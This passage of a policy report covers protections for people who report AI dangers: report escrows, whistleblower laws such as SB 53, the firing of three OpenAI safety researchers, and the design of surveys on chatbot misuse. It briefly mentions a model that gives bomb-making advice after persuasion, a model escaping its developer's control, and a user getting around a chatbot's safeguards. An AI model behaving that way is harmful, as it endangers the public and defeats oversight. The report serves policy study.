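| New York attorney general | Anyone with relevant inside knowledge | Unsafe or illegal practices | Attorney general's office | The recipient is outside the company |

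### Waiting for a second witness

Some employees would speak up if they knew a colleague would too. They can't easily find out, because asking around would expose them. An information escrow removes the need to ask. A third party holds each report and releases it only when a condition the reporter set is met, usually the arrival of a matching report.

Suppose two engineers separately notice that failed tests are disappearing. In March, one deposits a written account with an escrow service, tags it with the company's name and "altered safety results", and asks the service to do nothing unless someone else reports the same thing. The company and its regulator hear nothing. In May, the other engineer makes a similar deposit. A lawyer at the service sees that the two accounts describe the same practice and contacts each engineer separately. If both agree, the lawyer introduces them and they can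 report together. If either refuses, the other's account stays in escrow unless that engineer chooses to report alone.

The engineers gain a corroborating witness, but this may weaken their anonymity. If a manager knows that one of the four people with access reported the deletion, each has a 25% chance of being the source, and that rises to 50% if the manager knows that two of them did. An escrow helps people who are afraid of being alone or of not being believed more than it helps people who are afraid of being identified.

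### What happened with sexual misconduct reports

Callisto, an American nonprofit, built an escrow for students' reports of sexual assault. In its early version, described in Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*, a student could choose to have a report held until another student named the same perpetrator, and then sent to the university. Callisto later sent matched reports to a lawyer instead. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe encryption that prevents even this lawyer from reading an entry until at least one other user has named the same person.

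During a two-year pilot of the later service, 15% of the entries submitted for matching found a match, according to Callisto. Some matches linked people on different campuses, who would have been unlikely to find each other otherwise. The perpetrators in unmatched entries may still have had other victims, because the service could only match people who used it. The 15% figure doesn't show how many matched users went on to report, or whether they would have reported anyway.

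This method works better for sexual misconduct than for most AI incidents. If someone assaults several people, each of them might report it, and the service can match their reports by the perpetrator's name. An AI incident such as a deleted test may have only one witness and no obvious name to match.

### What Psst offers AI workers

Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs an escrow for information from people who work in technology or government. They can ask to speak to a lawyer for free right away, or wait until someone else deposits similar information. The deposit form also lets them store a dated record without showing it to anyone, which could help an engineer who is still unsure whether a strange result matters.

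Depositors choose their employer and the subject of their concern from menus, and Psst's lawyers at first looked for matches manually. Because depositors are seeking legal advice, legal privilege should protect what they write. But TIME notes that a Psst lawyer holds the key that decrypts deposits, so an opponent could sue to obtain it, and that privilege doesn't protect against someone who ignores the law.

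*Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*, by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes prototypes that would reduce the need to trust the lawyers. One prototype splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on independent servers, which release them only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another checks that someone works at the company. The employee sends an innocuous message, such as a grocery list containing a hidden code, from a work email address, and the email's digital signature proves where it came from. The company still has a copy of the email, so if it learned how the lists work, it might search for them.

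Automatic release would also make the choice of tags more important. The prototype treats two reports as a match if they name the same company and the same type of issue. Two engineers who both choose "AI safety" could trigger a release even if one is worried about a deleted test and the other about stolen model weights. Narrower tags would prevent this but would fail to match colleagues who describe the same problem differently. Broad tags also make it easier for a manager to deposit a fake concern to find out whether anyone has complained. A lawyer who reads both accounts before contacting anybody might catch a false match or a fake concern.

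Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in the test version of its safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Through matching, Psst had found at least one employee whose concern resembled a colleague's. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. This shows demand for confidential legal advice, but there is little evidence yet on whether matching brings forward people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

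### The lone witness

Someone who is the only witness will never find a match. Even with other witnesses, a match depends on their using the same service. If k other people know about the problem and each deposits a report with probability d, independently of the others, then

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − d)^k

The table assumes that one in ten witnesses would make a deposit.

| Other witnesses | Chance that the first depositor finds a match |
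|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

An escrow is therefore best at revealing problems that many people already know about, such as the German wiki. It is little help with a test that only four people could see, and waiting for a match may do harm if the model is about to be released. The first depositor may also feel that the problem is already being dealt with. A service can reduce this danger by asking depositors for a date after which a lawyer should contact them even without a match. If the risk is urgent, it should advise them not to wait.

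### Whether internal channels work

The best evidence that internal channels help comes from outside the AI industry. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) compares American companies using records from a large hotline provider. Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements afterwards. Perhaps the reports let them fix problems early, or perhaps well-run companies both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. A company therefore can't assume that more hotline use will reduce its lawsuits.

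Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing, are less encouraging for the employee. AIWI cites data showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, as did 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the figures can't be combined into a reliable estimate of the added risk. If they were the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the true ratio could be quite different. Still, an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and it often finds out through an internal report.

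Anonymity reduces that danger but may make the report less persuasive. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that senior internal auditors considered anonymous allegations less credible than those from named employees. A company can counter this by requiring investigators to check the same basic facts whether or not a report is anonymous, and to contact the reporter through the mailbox before closing an anonymous case for lack of evidence.

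Nobody outside the AI companies can yet tell whether their channels work. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies zero for measuring how well their systems work. Anthropic has since promised to monitor compliance with its policy and have it reviewed internally and externally, though AIWI did not know what the company would measure. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. Tracking the anonymous share over time could be especially useful to a company, because a sudden rise may mean that staff have become more afraid to give their names.

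## Protecting employees who report from retaliation

Once a manager works out who made a report, anonymity no longer helps and the employee has to rely on the law. Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. Many serious concerns about AI involve nothing illegal, because few laws set safety standards for models.

### A serious concern that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco finds in testing that a new model, after a little persuasion, gives expert advice on building conventional bombs and using them against crowds. The engineer's manager reads the results and approves the release anyway. The company has followed its published safety rules and said nothing false about the model. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses a similar example.

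LawAI considers California Labor Code 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It forbids employers to punish employees for reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law to the government or to someone in the company who can deal with it. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The engineer doesn't believe the company broke a law, so the section doesn't apply. A lawyer would probably look for a law the company might have broken, such as a consumer protection rule.

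SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies, but a programmer on another team who came across the same results probably would not, and neither would an outside contractor.

The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The model must contribute to it by giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law does not list help with conventional bombs, so the engineer has no protection, however many people might die.

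If the tests had shown expert help with a nerve agent instead, the engineer would have a good case. SB 53 would then protect a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not a report to a journalist or an outside research group.

SB 53 also helps employees indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Breaking a framework now breaks state law, and any employee can report that under Section 1102.5. An engineer who saw a colleague delete a failed test may therefore have better protection than the one with the bomb results, even if those results are far more dangerous.

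The engineer would be better protected in Illinois or New York. Illinois protects any employee who reports with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's Labor Law 740 has a similar test and also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers in New York must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. But these laws mainly protect people who work in those states, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

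The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report directly to an authority, and in limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public, they can make their report public.

The directive covers breaches of law, so it has the same gap as Section 1102.5. The gap is smaller in practice, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the model is offered in Europe and nothing has been done about the bomb advice, the engineer could argue that the company has breached this duty. But protection from retaliation comes from each member state's law, which someone employed in San Francisco might struggle to use.

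| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell | The engineer with the bomb results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Not protected |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Not protected |
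| Illinois | Employees | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Government, managers | Probably protected, if employed there |
| New York | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Managers, then public bodies | Probably protected, if employed there |
| EU | Anyone with a work connection to the company | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Possibly protected, if employed there |

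Even an employee with a protected concern has to show that they were punished because of the report, which is hard because employers seldom admit to retaliation. SB 53 makes this easier. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The burden of proof matters because the timing of a firing can't by itself show whether it was retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes such a case. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies.

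### How many people and dangers to cover

Critics say that SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than it appears to. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) says that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The earlier version that LawAI analysed would have covered contractors. But another change broadened the law by lowering the required risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

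Limiting the law's protection to staff responsible for serious risks leaves out people who may see a problem first, such as an engineer who runs the servers and notices an agent where it shouldn't be. People who test models only occasionally may also not know whether they qualify until a judge decides, long after they had to choose whether to report.

The main argument for narrow coverage is that broader protection could expose secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments copy it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but much weaker reasons to limit which employees or dangers the law covers, because an attorney general can receive a report about bombs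 without giving it to a competitor.

Trade secret law leaves another gap in protection. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer with the bomb results might risk a lawsuit by attaching them to a report, even in a state that protects the report itself. Lawmakers could extend the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

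The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the engineer wherever in the country they worked. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law was broken. This standard has long applied to federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The Act would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

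Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the bill in May 2025, when it went to the Senate's health and labour committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows that it was still there in July 2026. This was despite support from 22 groups, which had written to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

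In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed an amendment that would add almost the same protections to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the protections' best chance of reaching a vote. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft published that month, also has a section on retaliation. Employees can't rely on any of these proposals unless Congress enacts them.

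The federal bill has gaps too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could fail to protect outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. Californians could still report a breach of SB 53 under state law, but an outside evaluator might have no protection.

### Contracts and shares

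A confidentiality agreement forbids staff from revealing company information. A non-disparagement clause forbids them from criticising the company, even if what they say is true and already public. Either can deter someone from making a report that the law protects.

OpenAI used both in the exit agreements that became public in 2024. Departing employees had to accept the terms for life or lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws did not cover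 risky conduct that was still legal.

A clause can deter people even if a court would probably refuse to enforce it. Suppose a departing engineer could lose $2 million in vested shares by speaking out, but is 90% sure that a judge would reject the clause. Speaking out would still cost the engineer $200,000 on average, before legal fees, so most people would sign and keep quiet.

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the employees it covers from making protected reports. This rule helps only if those employees know about it, so companies should state the exception in the agreement, in plain words and with examples. "Nothing here stops you from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk" is more useful to a frightened engineer than "except as permitted by law".

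Unvested shares, which employees lose when they leave, can deter people from reporting even without a contract clause against it. An engineer who has $1 million in unvested shares and expects a 20% chance of dismissal after reporting a concern faces an expected loss of $200,000. If the law gives them an even chance of recovering the money, the expected loss falls to $100,000, but they may wait years to be paid.

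A company could reduce this fear by promising that anyone it dismisses within a year of making a report will keep earning shares until an independent reviewer has examined the dismissal. The promise would cost little if the company rarely dismissed such people. The company would also end up paying some people whose dismissal had nothing to do with their report, so it might set a time limit for the review.

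### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach independently.

OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say what information they had mishandled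 or how.

OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people also use them for ordinary privacy.

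OpenAI had other reasons to worry about its secrets getting out. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company may also have good reason to keep the details of an investigation private, because publishing them could reveal more secrets or complicate a lawsuit.

The researchers published their account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. They deny leaking a story to The Information about models that are harder to monitor, and say it damaged their own work. According to Constantin, they also say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

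Each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, reports his claim that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

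Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says she had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers, or that Korbak's job included working with METR. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the firings. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR in its statement to Fortune, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. Written reasons would have made it much easier to tell who was right.

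The letter's strongest argument is that the rules were unclear. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. That is a good reason to treat a mistake leniently, but he may still have broken a rule without realising it.

The researchers also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. But staff could become more cautious even if they don't believe OpenAI retaliated, because if they can't tell what the three did wrong, they can't be sure they aren't doing it themselves.

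Whistleblower law might not help the three much even if their account is right. Neither Section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects disclosures to METR or Redwood, which are not government bodies. Concerns the three raised with managers could qualify, but they would have to show that those concerns contributed to their dismissal. The researchers mostly describe themselves as doing their jobs, which these laws were not written to protect.

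On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three people it dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them, and gave the company until November 13 to answer. Their letter also says that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The letter, citing The New York Times, says executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

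### Which outside contacts are allowed

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Such access requires staff to talk to evaluators often and frankly. After the dismissals, staff know they could lose their jobs for talking in the wrong way.

Suppose an evaluator investigating a breach asks an engineer on a call whether the model behaved strangely in earlier tests. The engineer knows that it did, but those tests involved an unreleased model, so answering might reveal a secret. Asking a lawyer could take days, and a cautious engineer will probably say nothing, which might hide the cause of the breach.

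Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would name the organisations and specify what staff may tell each one, which messaging apps to use, and how long to keep messages. It would also name someone who can answer urgent questions within an hour and record the answer. An engineer who is unsure what they may say on a call could then check and call back that afternoon.

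No rule will cover every question, so the company also needs a safe harbour, a promise with stated limits not to punish people for what they report. It could promise not to dismiss anyone who oversteps by accident and reports it within two days. The promise would not cover deliberate leaks or repeated carelessness, much as aviation's immunity excludes deliberate violations. If Wang's account is accurate, this promise would have protected her from dismissal over the email.

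Evaluators also need protection, because a company that dislikes their findings can end the contract. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access. A contract could require the company to give written reasons for ending an evaluation early and to let the evaluator publish them.

### Whether protection and rewards bring more true reports

Protection from dismissal might encourage false reports as well as true ones. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could invent a safety concern so that firing them would look like retaliation.

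In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020, *Whistleblower protection*) found that participants made more true reports and more false ones when they could easily obtain protection by claiming to believe that their employer had done wrong. SB 53 also protects people based on what they believe, but it requires reasonable cause for the belief.

Whether stronger protection is worthwhile depends on how many more true and false reports it brings in. Suppose a company receives 12 reports a year, of which 10 are true. After it strengthens protection, it receives 40 a year, of which 30 are true. The share of true reports falls from 83% to 75%, and the company has 28 more reports to investigate, but it learns about 20 more real problems. When the reports concern dangerous models, learning about those problems justifies investigating eight more false reports.

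To discourage false reports about AI, it is better for lawmakers to punish only people who knew their report was false than to protect only those whose concerns turn out to be correct. Under the second rule, people with honest but uncertain concerns would stay silent too. The engineer with the bomb results, for example, can't prove before the release that anyone will use the model's advice.

Rewards can persuade people to report when protection alone does not. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which employees could expose lawbreaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose it and did not substantially weaken their other motives.

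Evidence from real frauds also suggests that rewards encourage employees to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

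Paying people to report can also be counterproductive. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel used survey experiments to compare rewards, protection and legal duties to report. They concluded that rewards may be unnecessary or do harm when people already feel a strong moral duty to report. That may describe many safety researchers, some of whom chose their jobs because they worry about AI. None of these studies looked at AI staff, though, so a company or regulator should test a reward before relying on it.

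Designing a reward for AI safety reports would be difficult. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and only when the penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps each fine at $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per fine, far less than the equity some engineers could lose. A dangerous but lawful release would bring no fine, so there would be no money to fund a reward.

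## Asking users about misuse and harm

Whistleblower laws protect people who work for a company, so a chatbot user who reports misuse or harm can rely on little except the company's own policies. As of 2026, those policies give some users good reason not to report.

### What companies do with what users type

OpenAI uses automated tools to scan conversations, and trained staff read the ones these tools flag. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers also consider the surrounding conversation and patterns in the user's behaviour. For a serious breach, the company may close the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. However, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most*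 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

Anthropic's terms are broader. ConductAtlas, which compares versions of company policies, reproduces the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026. The policy lets Anthropic share personal data with the police or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address fraud or other illegal activity, or enforce its terms. This could cover a user who confesses to fraud, even if nobody is in physical danger. Users can appeal against a ban, but in the second half of 2025 Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned only about 1,700 bans. This could be because most bans were justified or because the reviews were not very thorough.

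Some referrals have led to arrests. In September 2026 a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers reported the chat and deputies arrested her, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She later said she used AI like a "diary". Rijo reports that police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI told the FBI about his alleged plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Both cases involved alleged threats to life, which are very different from a survey answer about past fraud, but people who hear about such arrests may still hesitate to tell a chatbot company anything.

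Governments also ask for users' data. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both say they answer such requests only under valid legal process or in an emergency, though this does not limit what they disclose voluntarily. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and from both companies' reports on government requests.

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
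|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and similar data | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Conversations | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 | 0 |

OpenAI's numbers are rising quickly but remain tiny for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Civil lawsuits can reach far more people. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal court upheld orders that OpenAI give news organisations and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge rejected its argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy. In March another order covered 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI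 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Survey answers can also be used for enforcement. Claude interviews users for Anthropic's research through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. Anthropic collects the answers together with account data, and its terms allow it to use them to investigate crime and breaches of its usage policy. Its safety staff may also review flagged sessions, according to its description of interviews since March 2026. For the December 2025 interviews, Anthropic had promised to separate answers from users' IDs when its research teams read them, but the newer description does not include that promise.

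Under these terms, Anthropic could not promise users that their survey answers would never count against them, though none of this shows that it has punished anyone for an answer. A misuse survey requires that promise, so an outside organisation should run it.

### People harmed by AI, people who misuse it, and people who are both

Surveys that sort people into victims and offenders miss those who are both, such as a teenager who gets around a chatbot's safeguards and then follows its advice on self-harm. That teenager may be the person a company most needs to hear from. Other people fit only one category. A woman whose colleague makes a sexual deepfake of her has been harmed by AI, even if she has never used it. A fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot has misused AI and may not have been harmed at all.

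Researchers have studied sexual deepfakes more than most other kinds of misuse. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries by Umbach and colleagues (2024), 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share them. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2% said they had made one of someone else.

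An earlier survey produced a much higher figure. In 2019 Flynn and colleagues asked 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain whether anyone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them, and 14.1% said yes. The survey predates today's image generators, so the wording probably explains much of the difference, since "digitally altered" includes a face pasted onto a photograph with ordinary editing software.

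All three surveys used direct questions. People who have made deepfakes have a reason to deny it, and some victims do not know that the images exist, so the surveys may undercount both groups. Careless answers, however, raise the figures. If 3% of respondents ticked "yes" or "no" at random, that alone would add about 1.5 percentage points, close to the entire 1.8% who admitted involvement in Umbach's survey. Thorn's survey found three victims for every maker, but this does not prove that makers lied, because one student can make images of many classmates.

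Questions about harm from chatbots are often vaguer. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025, and 72% had used an AI companion, a chatbot designed for personal conversation. About a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did, which could be anything from a strange joke to encouragement of suicide. A more useful survey would ask what the chatbot said and then, separately, whether the teenager was injured, lost money or needed medical help afterwards.

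### What users were hiding in the early years of chatbots

Zhang and colleagues asked people why they had kept their chatbot use secret. In 77 cases, people gave a clear reason for hiding the use itself. The most common reason was moral doubt, in 26 cases. One person who had used ChatGPT for writing said, "It felt like I was cheating." In 15 cases, people feared that others would judge their personality or attitudes. In another 37 cases, they were hiding a sensitive subject, such as sex or health, rather than their use of AI.

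None of the reasons was fear of the AI company or the police. The study predates the arrests and court orders described above, so users may now answer differently. Its results still suggest a limit to what any promise can achieve, since a guarantee not to ban people does not address their moral doubts.

### A form, a chatbot or a person

People generally admit more to a computer than to a human interviewer. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked University of Maryland graduates about matters such as poor grades and compared the answers with university records. Graduates reported embarrassing facts most accurately on a web form, less accurately in an automated telephone survey, and least accurately to a telephone interviewer. Answers can also differ between computer and paper questionnaires. Turner and colleagues (1998) asked American boys aged 15 to 19 about sex with other males. When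 a computer read them the questions through headphones, 5.5% reported it, compared with 1.5% on paper.

A chatbot combines features of a form and an interviewer. Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that people talking to an animated interviewer on a screen were less afraid to disclose things when they believed a computer controlled it than when they believed a person did. But making the software more humanlike may undo this benefit. In a laboratory experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues (2018), people gave more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions when the chatbot was better at conversation.

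Today's chatbots converse far better than the ones in these experiments, so a plain form is the safer choice for a misuse survey. A form also avoids creating a transcript, in which people chatting about a fraud are likely to mention places, dates and names that could identify them.

Some respondents may use a chatbot to answer the survey. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites that pay participants. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted using AI, though the survey promised that the answer would not affect their pay. When the researchers asked a separate group on Prolific not to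 use AI, they flagged nobody in that group.

People who use AI to answer surveys could inflate estimates of misuse. The flagged respondents were more likely than others to say they had flown a drone, and only 67% passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the rest. Perhaps they were clicking at random. The flags are only a guess at who used AI, and they would miss someone who retyped an AI's answer.

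A survey that promises anonymity should not record how each person types, although Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes to catch people who answer with AI. The survey can instead use tick boxes rather than written answers, ask people not to use AI, include a comprehension question, and instruct any AI agent to identify itself. In Xu and Malkin's tests, agents that fill in web pages often said they were AI and declined to continue, though newer agents may behave differently.

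### A survey of 10,000 users from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know how many adult users have misused its product in the past year, and how many have come to harm. It pays a university institute to run a survey, under a contract that lets the institute publish whatever it finds. The company receives only totals.

The company picks 50,000 accounts at random from those active during the year, including any it has since banned, and emails them all the same link to the institute's website. The institute never sees the email addresses, and the company never sees individual answers. If one in five replies, there will be 10,000 respondents. Somebody could answer twice or forward the link, but giving each person a unique link would make the answers traceable. The sample also leaves out people harmed by AI who do not use this chatbot, such as many deepfake victims. Reaching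 them would require a separate survey of the general population.

People who have misused the chatbot may be less willing to reply. If 5% of those invited have used it to commit fraud and they are half as likely to respond as everyone else, only 2.6% of respondents will be people who have committed fraud with it. Rewording the questions cannot correct this. The institute can at least ask how often people use the chatbot and compare the answers with the company's totals for the 50,000 accounts, to see whether heavy users are underrepresented.

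The survey starts with a short privacy notice and a few easy questions about everyday use. Questions about harm come next and questions about misuse last, because people who have just been thinking about broken rules may not mention harm that resulted from breaking them. For the misuse section, the software randomly gives half the respondents direct questions and the other half crosswise questions, which each pair a sensitive statement with a harmless one about a birthday. Everyone also gets a question about a chatbot that does not exist, to measure careless answering.

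Each crosswise question must use a different person's birthday. If the questions about the invented chatbot and fraud used the same one, the answer to the first would reveal whether that birthday falls in the stated months, since nobody has used the invented chatbot. The answer to the second would then reveal whether the respondent had committed fraud, which neither answer would reveal alone.

Every page shows crisis line details and a button for leaving the survey. If help appeared only for people who reported harm, anyone looking at the screen could tell what they had answered. The crisis line notice also has to state that nobody will follow up, because a respondent in danger might otherwise wait for a call. A separate link that carries no survey answers can take people to a counsellor or the company's report form.

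The table shows what the survey would find on average if, as in the earlier comparison, half of those who have done something deny it when asked directly and 10% of people answer the crosswise questions at random. The crosswise figures are corrected for random answers, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Conduct in the past year | True share of respondents | Direct question (5,000 people) | Crosswise question (5,000 people) |
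|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off a chatbot's work as one's own where this was forbidden | 20% | 10% (0.4 points) | 20% (1.7 points) |
| Using a chatbot to deceive someone for money | 5% | 2.5% (0.2 points) | 5% (1.9 points) |
| Trying to use a chatbot to plan a violent attack | 0.1% | 0.05% (0.03 points) | 0.1% (2.0 points) |

The survey clearly shows that people are hiding something about the first kind of conduct. For fraud, the crosswise figure is closer to the truth on average, but chance could easily produce a gap of 2.5 points. The institute should therefore publish both figures and say that it cannot tell whether people lied.

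The survey can also show whether people who are harmed are more likely to break rules. Suppose 10% of respondents report harm, and 15% of those have committed fraud, compared with about 4% of everyone else. The crosswise half would include about 500 harmed people, and the estimate of their fraud rate would have a standard error of about four points, even before correcting for random answers. The survey could detect a difference this large, but not one half the size.

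### Misuse too rare for a survey

The rate in the last row of the table is too small for this survey to measure. If 0.1% of users have tried to plan an attack, ten of the 10,000 respondents have done so. Even if all 10,000 answered the crosswise question and followed the instructions perfectly, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, nine times the rate the company wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about three million respondents.

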